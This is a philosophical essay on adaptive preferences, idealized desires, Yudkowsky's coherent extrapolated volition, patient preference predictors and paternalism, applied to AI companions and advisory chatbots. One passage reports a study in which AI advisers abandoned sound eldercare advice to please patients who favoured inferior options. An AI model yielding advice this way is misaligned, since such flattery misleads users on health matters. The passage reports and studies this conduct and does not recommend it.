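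La Fontaine's French version of the fable ends by asking whether the fox had not done better than to complain. Elster uses the line as the epigraph to the chapter on the subject in his book *Sour Grapes*, and several philosophers think the fox's response can be defended. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is roughly whether the person would endorse the preference if they reflected on it, even if they never do. An aging runner's new love of walking would pass. Ruth's fondness for the companion might also pass, if she would still like it after thinking about why she does.

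Bruckner's test relies on reflection, which limited options can also shape. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to want to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but when she reflects, she disapproves of her reluctance rather than the obedience. Her disapproval may be more adapted to her limited options than her reluctance is. The test works better for people whose standards come from outside the situation they are judging.

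Uma Narayan objects to the view that women under constraint don't know what they are missing. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), she discusses women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who live in partial seclusion and veil in public. They find the veil restrictive in some ways, but it also brings them respectability and standing, and they would lose a great deal by defying the custom. Narayan describes this as bargaining with patriarchy. The women have little power over the terms, but they know what they are giving up and getting in return.

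Many AI users may be bargaining in the same way. Someone who can't afford a therapist may know that a chatbot is second best and use it anyway. Telling them that their preference is distorted would be insulting and false. Narayan's point implies that they could probably describe the deal accurately if the developer asked. But it doesn't make their ratings better evidence that the chatbot is good, because a person can bargain shrewdly and still get a bad deal when the other side sets the terms.

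Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and later work that people misuse the concept of adaptive preference against disabled people. When a disabled person says they are happy as they are, others reply that they have merely adapted. But calling their contentment a distortion already assumes that disability makes life worse, so it can't support that assumption. The same reasoning would allow a hostile society to dismiss gay people who say they are glad to be gay. Barnes thinks disbelieving disabled people on these grounds is an injustice to them as witnesses to their own lives.

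Her argument is strongest against blanket dismissals. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the usual accounts, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, would support a general claim that disabled people's judgments of their lives are distorted. Both require looking at the particular person. Clean water is an easier case because there is evidence, independent of anyone's preferences, that dirty water makes people ill.

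Begon suggests that critics and defenders are often talking about different things. A preference may be an unreliable guide to what is good for a person or to what society owes them, and only the first kind of unreliability casts doubt on the person's judgment. A town should build a ramp to its library even if a wheelchair user is right that her life is going well without access to it. A lonely person may be right that an AI companion makes them happy, but that doesn't settle whether they are entitled to better social care.

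### How people with serious disabilities rate their lives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* reports that the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to the denial of life-saving treatment to disabled infants and to some health systems placing a lower value on disabled people's lives.

Outsiders expect life with a disability to be much worse than disabled people report. Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, surveyed 233 emergency doctors, nurses and technicians at three American trauma centers. Only 18% imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of a comparison group with such injuries were glad. Of the staff, 17% expected their quality of life would be average or better, while 86% of the injured people said theirs was.

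People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralyzed, and often communicate by moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take a survey. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their well-being, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. The scale ran from −5 (as bad as the worst period of the person's life) to +5 (as good as the best period before the syndrome began), which makes it less likely that respondents were calling themselves happy only by the standards of paralysis. However, the result leaves out most of those invited, and unhappy people may have been less willing or able to answer.

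Studies that follow people over time are less encouraging. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used yearly surveys of 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled while the surveys were running. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the country and the severity of the disability, and recovered little afterward. These results are compatible with the high ratings in the other studies, because someone's satisfaction can fall a long way and still be much higher than an outsider would guess.

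These findings don't show whose judgment is mistaken. The hospital staff may have thought only about what an injury takes away and forgotten that injured people still have friends, work and humor. Or the injured people may have lowered their standards, so that "average" meant something different to them than to the staff. Both groups might also be right, if the patients were reporting how satisfied they felt and the staff were thinking about the abilities they would lose. The fall in satisfaction that Lucas found doesn't settle the question either, because new disabilities often bring poverty and exclusion as well as impairment.

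Elster suggests giving extra weight to the preferences of people who have lived both ways. But in *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues found that people whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with a colostomy lower than people who still had one did. The former patients may remember the colostomy as worse than it was, but the current patients, who know it best, also have the most reason to come to accept it.

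### Ratings from people with no better option

AI developers face a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose users rate a service by how far it exceeds what they would otherwise expect, with all values on a scale from 0 to 10. Isolated users expect 2 and well-connected users expect 8. Service A is worth 5 to everyone, and equal numbers of both groups use it. Service B is worth 3, and only isolated users use it.

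| Service | True value | Rating from isolated users | Rating from well-connected users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | +1 | (none) | +1 |

B gets the higher average although it is worse for everybody. A's average would also rise, from 0 to +3, if its well-connected users left. Real ratings are less tidy, since people also judge a service against their hopes and against other apps. But whenever people's alternatives affect their ratings, a difference in averages may reflect who the users are rather than how good each service is.

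The isolated users' ratings are still good evidence that these people are better off with B than with nothing, which a developer needs to know before shutting the service down. But the ratings do little to show that B is good enough, or that the developer should offer it to people who have better alternatives.

Ratings can also fall when people's options improve. Elster cites a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, which found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common. The usual explanation is that frequent promotions raised hopes too high. Elster suggests an alternative explanation, that soldiers no longer had to persuade themselves they didn't want promotion once it became a real possibility. An isolated user who starts to make friends might likewise become more critical of a companion app, and a developer who saw only the lower rating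 might think the app had got worse.

### What studies of AI companions can establish

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. A further study found reductions in loneliness over a week. These results give isolated people a good reason to rate companions highly. But the researchers did not compare companions with established friendships, which many isolated people lack, and a week is too short to show whether users' standards change.

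*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and found that those with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. This use was associated with lower well-being, especially when it was intensive and the person had little human support. Because the survey measured people only once, it can't show whether companionship with a chatbot lowered their well-being or unhappy people sought it out. The later survey that followed Character.AI users for about a year at least establishes an order in time, but people still chose how much to use the chatbots.

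The experiments that assigned people to different chatbots avoid this problem, but they did not test whether preferences adapt to limited options. Participants in the three-week experiment had not lost any of their other options, so the affirming AI's behavior made them more willing to confide in it.

These studies do not establish that isolated users come to prefer AI because they have given up on people, though the idea is plausible. They also don't show that AI companions make most users lonelier in the long run, or that taking a companion away would lead anyone back to human company. For someone like Ruth, losing it might only make the evenings lonelier.

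Researchers could run a more direct experiment based on Elster's point about reversibility. They could recruit isolated people who say they prefer an AI companion, and offer a random half of them regular human company that is easy to reach and that they are free to refuse. If many of those people came to prefer human company, then preferred the AI again when the offer ended, their original preference was probably an adaptation to isolation. If they tried human company and still preferred the AI, it would be much harder to say that they had merely settled for it.

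## What users would endorse if better informed

A user may approve of an AI's behavior only because of a false belief, so philosophers and some AI researchers have proposed judging the behavior by what the user would endorse with full information and clear reasoning. This standard seems to fix several faults of ordinary approval. A user who knew that an answer contained a hidden mistake would not accept it, and someone who had stopped wanting human company because they had none might want it again if they understood what they were missing.

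Philosophers developed the idea of informed desires to explain what is good for a person. Sobel (2009) gives two examples in *Subjectivism and Idealization* of how actual desires can mislead. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. *On the limits of idealized values* adds the case of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is a robot with no feelings, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew.

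It is easy to say what Alfred would want if he were better informed because his problem comes from a single missing fact, but most decisions are more complicated.

### A user who wants to stop a medicine

Suppose Maya has taken an antidepressant for three years. She feels well, so she thinks she no longer needs the drug, and she also thinks it has dulled her emotions. She tells a chatbot that she is going to stop taking it tonight and asks for its support.

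Maya would probably give encouragement a thumbs-up, and an AI might well encourage her. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI advisers on 112 eldercare cases in which patients could plausibly ask about their own care. By the fifth turn, the advisers had switched their advice in 14.5% of cases when the patient was neutral and 45.3% when the patient preferred an inferior option.

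Maya doesn't know that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms such as dizziness and anxiety, which is why doctors usually reduce the dose gradually. She also doesn't know that many people who feel well on an antidepressant relapse without it. In *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, Lewis, Marston and colleagues (2021) followed 478 British patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. Within a year, 56% of those who came off the drug had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who stayed on it.

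The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires like Maya's in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant available facts and reasons about them without logical mistakes. Nobody may add praise, blame or rewards, because only facts and logic should change the desire. Brandt expected this process to weaken many desires, such as those based on false beliefs or a few atypical experiences.

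Maya would probably not want to stop tonight if she knew about withdrawal, but she might well still want to feel things more strongly. Brandt's test therefore counts against encouraging her to stop tonight, but not against helping her ask her doctor about a gradual reduction. Whether she would go through with the reduction depends on how she weighs dulled emotions against an extra 17 percentage points of risk, and more facts may not settle that.

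What a better-informed Maya would want for herself, though, isn't always good for the actual Maya. The better-informed Maya has no reason to ask a pharmacist about withdrawal, because she already knows the answer, but the actual Maya should ask. Imagining someone as better informed can change the facts that determine what they need, and philosophers call the mistake of overlooking this the conditional fallacy.

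### Railton's ideal advisor

Peter Railton designed his account of what is good for a person to avoid the conditional fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage from his article "Moral Realism" (1986). Railton imagines turning a person, A, into an ideal advisor, A+, by giving them unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of their own body, mind, history and circumstances. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for A+.

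In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An ideal version of Lonnie, who knows this, would want him to want clear liquids instead.

Maya's ideal advisor, Maya+, would likewise want her to find out about withdrawal before she did anything. But Maya+ would also know something that no doctor does, which is whether Maya is going to relapse. To see how much this matters, suppose that the trial's figures apply to people like Maya, and that the drug never causes a relapse that stopping would have prevented. Then, of every 100 such people:

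- 39 would relapse within a year whether or not they stopped
- 17 would relapse only if they stopped
- 44 would not relapse either way

So stopping would make no difference to whether 83 of the 100 relapsed. If the drug was dulling their emotions, their ideal advisors would probably want them to come off it gradually, or perhaps to try something else. The advisors of the other 17 might well want them to continue. (This ignores how soon or how badly people relapse.)

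Brandt's test gives all 100 people the same facts, because it uses only the available information. Railton's account can give them different answers, depending on something that nobody can find out in advance. Maya's ideal advisor might therefore reject a chatbot's advice even if it was the best advice the evidence supported. The chatbot would only have been unlucky, which is a reason not to use Railton's standard for what is good for Maya to judge how the chatbot should have acted.

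### Could one mind compare very different lives?

Maya+ has to know what life would be like both with and without the drug. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), Sobel doubted that one advisor could know what every life open to a person would be like. A description may not be enough, since some experiences are hard to grasp without having them. But if the advisor tries out the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how the later ones feel.

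Sobel uses the example of a first kiss. Someone who has already experienced several possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Whole ways of life raise the same problem. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish may be not knowing much about the alternatives, and an advisor who has tried them all can't have that experience.

Sobel also considered whether the advisor could forget each life before trying the next and recover all the memories at the end. He doubted that anyone's reaction to suddenly remembering so many lives would be a sound basis for comparing them.

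His objection is most serious for choices that would make someone a very different person. Maya's choice is smaller, and she has lived both with and without the drug. But she may misremember, as the former colostomy patients may have, and recall her emotions before the drug as richer than they were. She could answer without a perfect comparison, but she should not be too sure.

### Why should an ideal self have authority?

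Connie Rosati raised a different objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). She asked why the actual person should care what the ideal advisor thinks, even if the advisor could compare every life. Learning so much would change Maya's personality as well as her opinions. Maya+ might no longer be bothered by dulled emotions, or might find ordinary worries trivial. If someone tells Maya that an all-knowing being who used to be her would want her to stay on the drug, she can reasonably ask why that should matter to her.

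Sobel's 1994 article contains an extreme version of this worry. An advisor with vastly greater powers might see the ordinary Maya's life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and so give the terrible advice that such a life is not worth living.

Railton also wanted to avoid alienating people from their own good, so the dispute is partly about how much the advisor can differ from the person being advised. In his 2009 article, Sobel points out that people willingly ask locals which restaurants are good. It would be very odd not to ask because the desires you would form after hearing the answer seemed alien. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it is not alienated from that pleasure just because they don't want it yet.

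This is persuasive when the advisor differs from the person only in what they know about the options. Maya could learn about withdrawal, change her mind and regard the new opinion as her own. It is less persuasive if the advisor also has a different temperament. Rosati later suggested that the ideal conditions should be ones the actual person would accept as giving the advice authority. Maya might accept correction from a version of herself who had read the trial, but not from one who had stopped caring about feeling things.

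Rosati's suggestion makes the advice less alienating, but it also allows some of the person's mistakes to influence the advice again. If Maya believed that drug companies had faked every trial, she might refuse to recognize any advisor who trusted a trial's results.

### Why idealize at all?

Brandt and Railton belong to a tradition that explains what is good for people in terms of their attitudes. On this view, something is good for Maya because she wants it, or would want it under the right conditions. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked how these philosophers can justify adding the conditions.

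He compared desires to a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, which may be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if Maya's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them first. The natural reason is that informed desires are a better guide to what is good for her, but that assumes some things are good for her regardless of what she wants.

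One reply is that idealized desires give more believable results than actual ones. Enoch thinks a theory needs some reason for its conditions besides the fact that they produce the answers people expected. Another reply is that people ordinarily trust their desires more when they are well informed. Enoch agrees, but thinks this is because they assume there are independent facts about value to discover. He accepts that philosophers can escape the objection if they openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that many leading defenders of idealization, including Brandt and Railton, were doing that.

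Sobel's main answer is that idealization gives people an accurate forecast of what their options would be like. He compares it to finding out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. You might have them clear their palate between flavors, vary the order, and make sure they haven't just brushed their teeth, so that they respond to the flavor itself. You could take these precautions without knowing or caring which flavor would win, and without assuming that there is a correct favorite apart from the person's tastes.

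Sobel thinks a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is. Maya wants to stop tonight, but she imagines stopping without dizziness or anxiety, which may not be possible. Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

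Sobel's answer seems good, but it justifies only changes that give the person a more accurate picture of the options. It gives no reason to imagine Maya as braver or more patient than she is, unless she needs those traits to see her options accurately.

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by using what users would endorse if better informed only as evidence of what is good for them. Enoch does not object to this use, because considering what users would endorse with better information is then like checking a watch's battery before relying on it for the time. But the developer then has to accept that other evidence, such as relapse rates, may sometimes be better.

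### Choosing the conditions

A developer can ask a user what they think of an AI's behavior, but can only predict what they would think if they were better informed, and no better-informed version of the user exists to correct a wrong prediction. This makes it easy to defend almost any behavior by claiming that the user would have endorsed it if they had understood. Political philosophers have long distrusted this argument when governments make it.

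Whoever makes the prediction also has to decide what counts as better conditions, and philosophers disagree about this. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. These conditions could lead to different verdicts on Maya's plan.

| Conditions | What Maya might endorse |
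|---|---|
| No false beliefs (Williams) | Stopping tonight, if she has never thought about withdrawal and so has no false belief about it |
| Available facts and logic (Brandt) | Reducing the dose gradually or continuing, depending on how she weighs the risk of relapse |
| Accurate imagination (Lewis) | Either of these, depending on how bad a relapse and how good stronger emotions would feel to her |
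| Complete knowledge (Railton) | Reducing the dose gradually if this would not make her relapse, and perhaps continuing if it would |

People who agree on the facts can still present them in ways that influence what a user would endorse. Maya may decide to stay on the drug if she spends an hour vividly recalling her worst months of depression, but to come off it if she spends the hour recalling what it was like to fall in love. Everything she recalls could be true in both cases. A drug company and a campaign against antidepressants could therefore each make her "better informed" and get the answer it wanted.

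A developer could reduce this problem by checking whether a verdict holds under several reasonable sets of conditions. Under almost any conditions in which she knew about withdrawal, Maya would reject stopping abruptly, so the chatbot can be fairly confident that encouraging it would be wrong. Whether she should reduce the dose at all depends much more on the conditions, so the chatbot has no good basis for telling her what she really wants and should help her think it through with her doctor.

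### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some AI researchers have hoped that a sufficiently capable AI could work out for itself what people would endorse if they were better informed. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which describes what a very powerful AI should try to do for humanity.

What people decide can differ from what they want. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* recounts an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him. You can instead work out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and give him box B.

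Yudkowsky wanted an AI to estimate what all of us would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to our own ideals, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act where these wishes converged and supported one another, and it would interpret them as we would want it to. He thought stopping the AI from doing something should require less agreement than getting it to act.

He also described three ways in which such an estimate could be weak. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Maya's wish not to stop abruptly involves very little distance, since a leaflet about withdrawal would probably convince her. If an AI told her that after a thousand years of thought she would want to give up medicine altogether, the distance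 would be much greater, because she would have to take a great deal on trust.

Requiring that we come closer to our own ideals gives those ideals some control over the result, much as Rosati's suggestion does, but perhaps not enough. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a modern computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain kind of abstract simulation always dies out. If enough extra knowledge would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, the extrapolated wishes might have little to do with anything the hunter-gatherer cares about.

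The conditions also leave open the order in which people learn things and whose arguments they hear first, so a person who studied with monks might end up with different ideals from one who studied with economists. If the results differ, requiring agreement protects people from having somebody else's ideals imposed on them, but it may also leave the AI with little to act on.

Yudkowsky described a goal but gave no procedure that anyone could run to reach it. Nobody has tested whether human wishes would converge under his conditions, and it is hard to see how to test this.

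### Predicting what patients would choose

Doctors and families already have to guess what patients who can't decide for themselves would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue treatment.

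In many countries, relatives who decide for a patient who can't are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Better predictions can help only with the factual question.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which relatives were wrong about what patients would want about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues call their accuracy only slightly better than chance, which seems harsh if chance means being wrong half the time. But that is still a lot of mistakes about matters of life and death, and many relatives find the responsibility distressing.

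In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what people of the patient's age, sex and background usually want. Critics objected that this would not respect the patient as an individual, because it would ignore her own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalized version called the P4.

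To build a P4 for S, a developer would further train a language model on text by or about her. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records and any answers she had given to questions about hypothetical treatments. The P4 would estimate which treatment she would choose, how strongly and how confidently she would prefer it, and how much she would want her family involved. It might predict that S would want to continue even if most young women like her would not. Earp and colleagues want use of the P4 to be voluntary, with people deciding in advance which of their data it may use.

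The P4 involves much less idealization than Railton's advisor. It is supposed to estimate what S would say if she could decide again, not what she would say if she also had no mistaken beliefs. Suppose she had wrongly thought that most people in a vegetative state eventually recover. Her emails would reflect this belief, and the prediction might too. To correct for it, someone would have to estimate how she would have reacted to the truth, and her emails might contain no evidence of that.

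### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the P4 faces a dilemma. If S's emails and records show what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them and don't need a model to imitate her. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training data. Marchegiani imagines a model that predicts a patient would refuse life support because the patient orders Chinese takeout and watches horror films. Even if correct, that prediction would rest on the kind of group statistics that the P4 was meant to replace.

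The output could also mislead, because a model that has learned S's way of writing may sound like her even when its answer is a guess. Training also removes useful context. A remark about never wanting to live "like that" means something different in a serious talk with a doctor than in a joke ten years earlier, but the model may treat the two remarks alike.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's data for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or count against a treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them.

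The dilemma is slightly too simple. S might never have written about artificial feeding but might have made dozens of smaller choices between comfort and more time, none of which would settle the matter alone. A model might combine these clues better than a tired relative could. But a family can't tell from a fluent answer whether the model has done this or made something up, so there is still a strong case for showing them the original statements. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical P4 that cites its evidence, such as an email from the patient to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke, saying that the patient would never want to be kept alive like that. Citing such evidence would meet part of Marchegiani's objection.

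### What the first tests measured

Researchers have started to test such predictions. Earp and colleagues report that a prototype by Starke and others, who had criticized the P4, reached an accuracy of up to 70.6% using somewhat different machine-learning methods. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, now an old model, was given some of a person's choices between hypothetical treatments and predicted the rest with about 70% accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten and then leveled off. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype.

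The first two results are about as good as the usual estimates of relatives' accuracy, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same choice. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, a program that always predicted refusal would be right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual.

Supporters of the P4 also cite a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed people and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model got about 69% of the answers right. The widely quoted figure of 85% is that accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani points out that the model could read each interview when it answered, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of scattered writing through training.

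All these tests compare predictions with what people said when they could speak for themselves. That is the best comparison available, but people's answers can change. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people tried a prototype AI agent that would make medical decisions for them. Nine revised at least one stated preference over five rounds of scenarios. One participant sharply lowered their tolerance for pain and cost after considering what resuscitation would involve. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes were stable, but about 30% changed in ways that were hard to predict.

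A predictor that matched the participants' first answers perfectly would have been wrong about what several of them wanted an hour later. The later answers were probably better considered, and so closer to idealized endorsement, but the participants were still imagining an illness they didn't have. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because the patient may die or recover with different values. They argue that relatives' guesses can't be fully checked either, so a P4 should be judged by whether it does better than relatives.

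Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using AI predictions of a patient's preferences to help decide what is in the patient's best interests. People could then weigh a prediction against other evidence about what is good for the patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favors digital tools that help people make their own choices while they can.

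Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, for combining prediction with choice. A P4 could fill in a draft of someone's advance directive, the document that records their wishes for future treatment, while they can still read and correct it. The directive would then contain wishes the person had actually endorsed rather than a guess about what they would endorse. An AI can do the same for most of its users, because they can answer questions. Instead of simulating a better-informed Maya, the chatbot can tell her about withdrawal and relapse and ask her what she wants to do.

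## Reasons to respect what users actually accept

Suppose the chatbot tells Maya about withdrawal and relapse, and she decides to come off the drug gradually, although the chatbot thinks she should stay on it. She may be making a mistake, but the decision is hers, and most people would say the chatbot should not lie to keep her on the drug. A person's acceptance can have authority even when it is poor evidence that they are choosing well. Philosophers have explained this authority in several ways, and their explanations also help show where it ends.

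### Mill on knowledge and choice

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for leaving adults alone in matters that mainly concern themselves, partly because people usually know their own circumstances and feelings much better than outsiders do. Outsiders who interfere will therefore probably do it wrongly and in the wrong place. Mill thought people should take account of what others have learned, but he left it to each adult to work out which parts apply to their own circumstances and character.

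The evidence that users accept many wrong answers is compatible with Mill's argument, because the users in those studies were mostly judging facts about medicine, programming or logic, and Mill never claimed that everyone is an expert on those. His argument is strongest for decisions that depend on people's knowledge of their own lives. A chatbot may have more information than Maya about relapse rates, but it has much less about how her dulled emotions affect her life, because it has only what she has typed.

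His other reason is that choosing has value in itself. People develop judgment by using it, as they do muscles. A way of living can also be best for someone "because it is his own mode" (Mill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*). If an AI arranged Maya's life perfectly without consulting her, she would get less practice at running it, and it would be less her own.

Both reasons have gaps. Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, notes that whether freedom develops people's character is an empirical question. One of Mill's early critics had observed that strict settings, such as Puritan communities and armies, produce independent-minded people at least as often as freer ones do. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, adds that Mill showed that people always lose something when others impose their judgment by force, but not that this loss always outweighs the harm prevented.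 Mill himself made an exception for people who want to sell themselves into slavery.

Feinberg himself holds that people's right to run their lives does not depend on whether they run them well. In the rare cases where the right conflicts with what is good for the person, the right takes priority. He asks readers who find this absurd to imagine being overruled. They would welcome correction of a factual mistake, but if the disagreement was about which risks were worth taking, they would not want another person's values forced on them. They might later regret the choice and still not wish that someone had stopped them.

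### A right to choose badly

In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people can have a right to do morally wrong things as well as unwise ones. The right doesn't make the act any better, but others may not interfere. According to Pomona College's outline of the article, Waldron also made the stronger claim that such rights must exist, given what rights are. Muñoz gives wasting money and voting for bad candidates as examples in *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of a book of the same name. He explains that, for Waldron, rights would not truly protect autonomy if they covered only harmless choices, such as chocolate or vanilla ice cream.

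Suppose a user compares two candidates with an AI's help and decides to vote for the one who would do more harm. The AI could point out the problems with that candidate's policies. But giving the user the wrong address for the polling station would violate the user's right to vote, even if it led to a better result.

*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) argues that autonomy doesn't require a right to do wrong, because people can shape their lives by choosing among permissible options, as long as the options differ enough. Someone deciding whether to become a nurse or a musician faces a serious choice, though neither option is wrong. On this view, people's sense that there is a right to do wrong comes from a principle of caution. *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* finds the idea of such a right coherent, but accepts that some objections may limit how often and how strongly autonomy supports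 one.

For AI systems, caution may be reason enough not to interfere with users' choices. A system that advises millions of people will sometimes misjudge which choices are wrong, and it may make the same mistake with every user.

The right Waldron describes only protects people from interference. A user's right to waste their money doesn't entitle them to an AI's help in doing so, or to its praise afterward.

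### Values that a person rejects

Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, argued that overriding people's values often fails even to help them. He thought that nothing can make a person's life better unless that person comes to see its value. For example, a misanthrope who is loved by many people but thinks their love is worthless gains little from it. Suppose the company behind Ruth's AI companion limits her to an hour each evening so that she will seek out other people. If she joins a chess club and always thinks it pointless, then on Dworkin's view the club has not improved her life.

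This argument is more persuasive about friendship or religion than about health, because a vaccine protects even people who think vaccines are worthless. It is also unclear what to conclude when people change their minds. Ruth might love the club for five years and then decide she had wasted her time there.

Dworkin accepted that people sometimes come to endorse what others forced on them, as when someone is glad that their parents made them practice music as a child. But he thought this endorsement doesn't count if the method that produced it left the person less able to think critically. *Liberalism and Paternalism*, a critique of his argument, calls his limits on which endorsements count arbitrary. It also objects that he focuses on profound convictions, while people hold many convictions without much reflection.

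The point about unreflective convictions is good. Someone who always clicks on the first answer probably hasn't built their life around the habit, and changing it would hardly threaten their values. But Dworkin's limit on endorsement seems necessary for AI. Without it, a company could override its users' wishes and then defend itself on the grounds that the system had made them glad of it.

### Agreement that never happened

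The company might say that Ruth would agree to the one-hour limit if she were wiser. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar argument to defend principles of justice, saying that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents or tastes. Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all."

He gives the example of two people who discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to cancel the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player could argue that the other would have agreed to cancel if they had discussed it before the game, but this just means that canceling is fair. If it is fair, they should cancel for that reason, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. If they had actually agreed beforehand, the agreement would be a further reason to cancel, even if one of them had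 misjudged their own interests in making it.

Dworkin also imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but nobody asked. On Tuesday he learns it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

The company imagines a Ruth who knows more than the real Ruth does, whereas Dworkin knew less on Monday than he did later. Her imagined answer may therefore be better evidence of what is good for her, but it still does not give the company her permission.

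What someone would have agreed to does sometimes matter. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, Dworkin thinks this helps to justify giving him one. The doctor can't ask the man and is relying on what he wants at the time. But the company can ask Ruth, and if she says no, a prediction that she would say yes under other conditions does not cancel her answer.

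Berlin accepted that forcing people to do something for their own good may occasionally benefit them. But he warned that rulers may go further and claim that a person's "real" self has already chosen what they are imposing, so they aren't forcing anyone. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what people would choose if they were different as what they actually choose. Rulers who believe this claim can ignore, bully or even torture people in the name of their "real" selves.

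A company that overrides Ruth on behalf of her wiser self does something far milder, but it can dismiss her objections in the same way. If she complains, it can take the complaint as a sign that she isn't wise yet. It also never has to admit that it has overruled her, or that the limit also reduces its computing costs. If the company instead says it thinks heavy use is bad for her, she can ask for its evidence and dispute it.

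Companies have more freedom than governments in some respects. No company has to sell Ruth unlimited conversation, and she can cancel her subscription. A one-hour limit could be reasonable if the company tells her about it before she signs up. But the company should present the limit as its own decision, not hers.

### Is the choice the user's own?

Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A passerby may hold him back if there is no time to warn him or he doesn't speak the language. Under soft paternalism, the passerby may do this only to find out whether the man knows about the danger, and must let him go if he does. Under hard paternalism, the passerby may sometimes keep holding him even then, for his own good.

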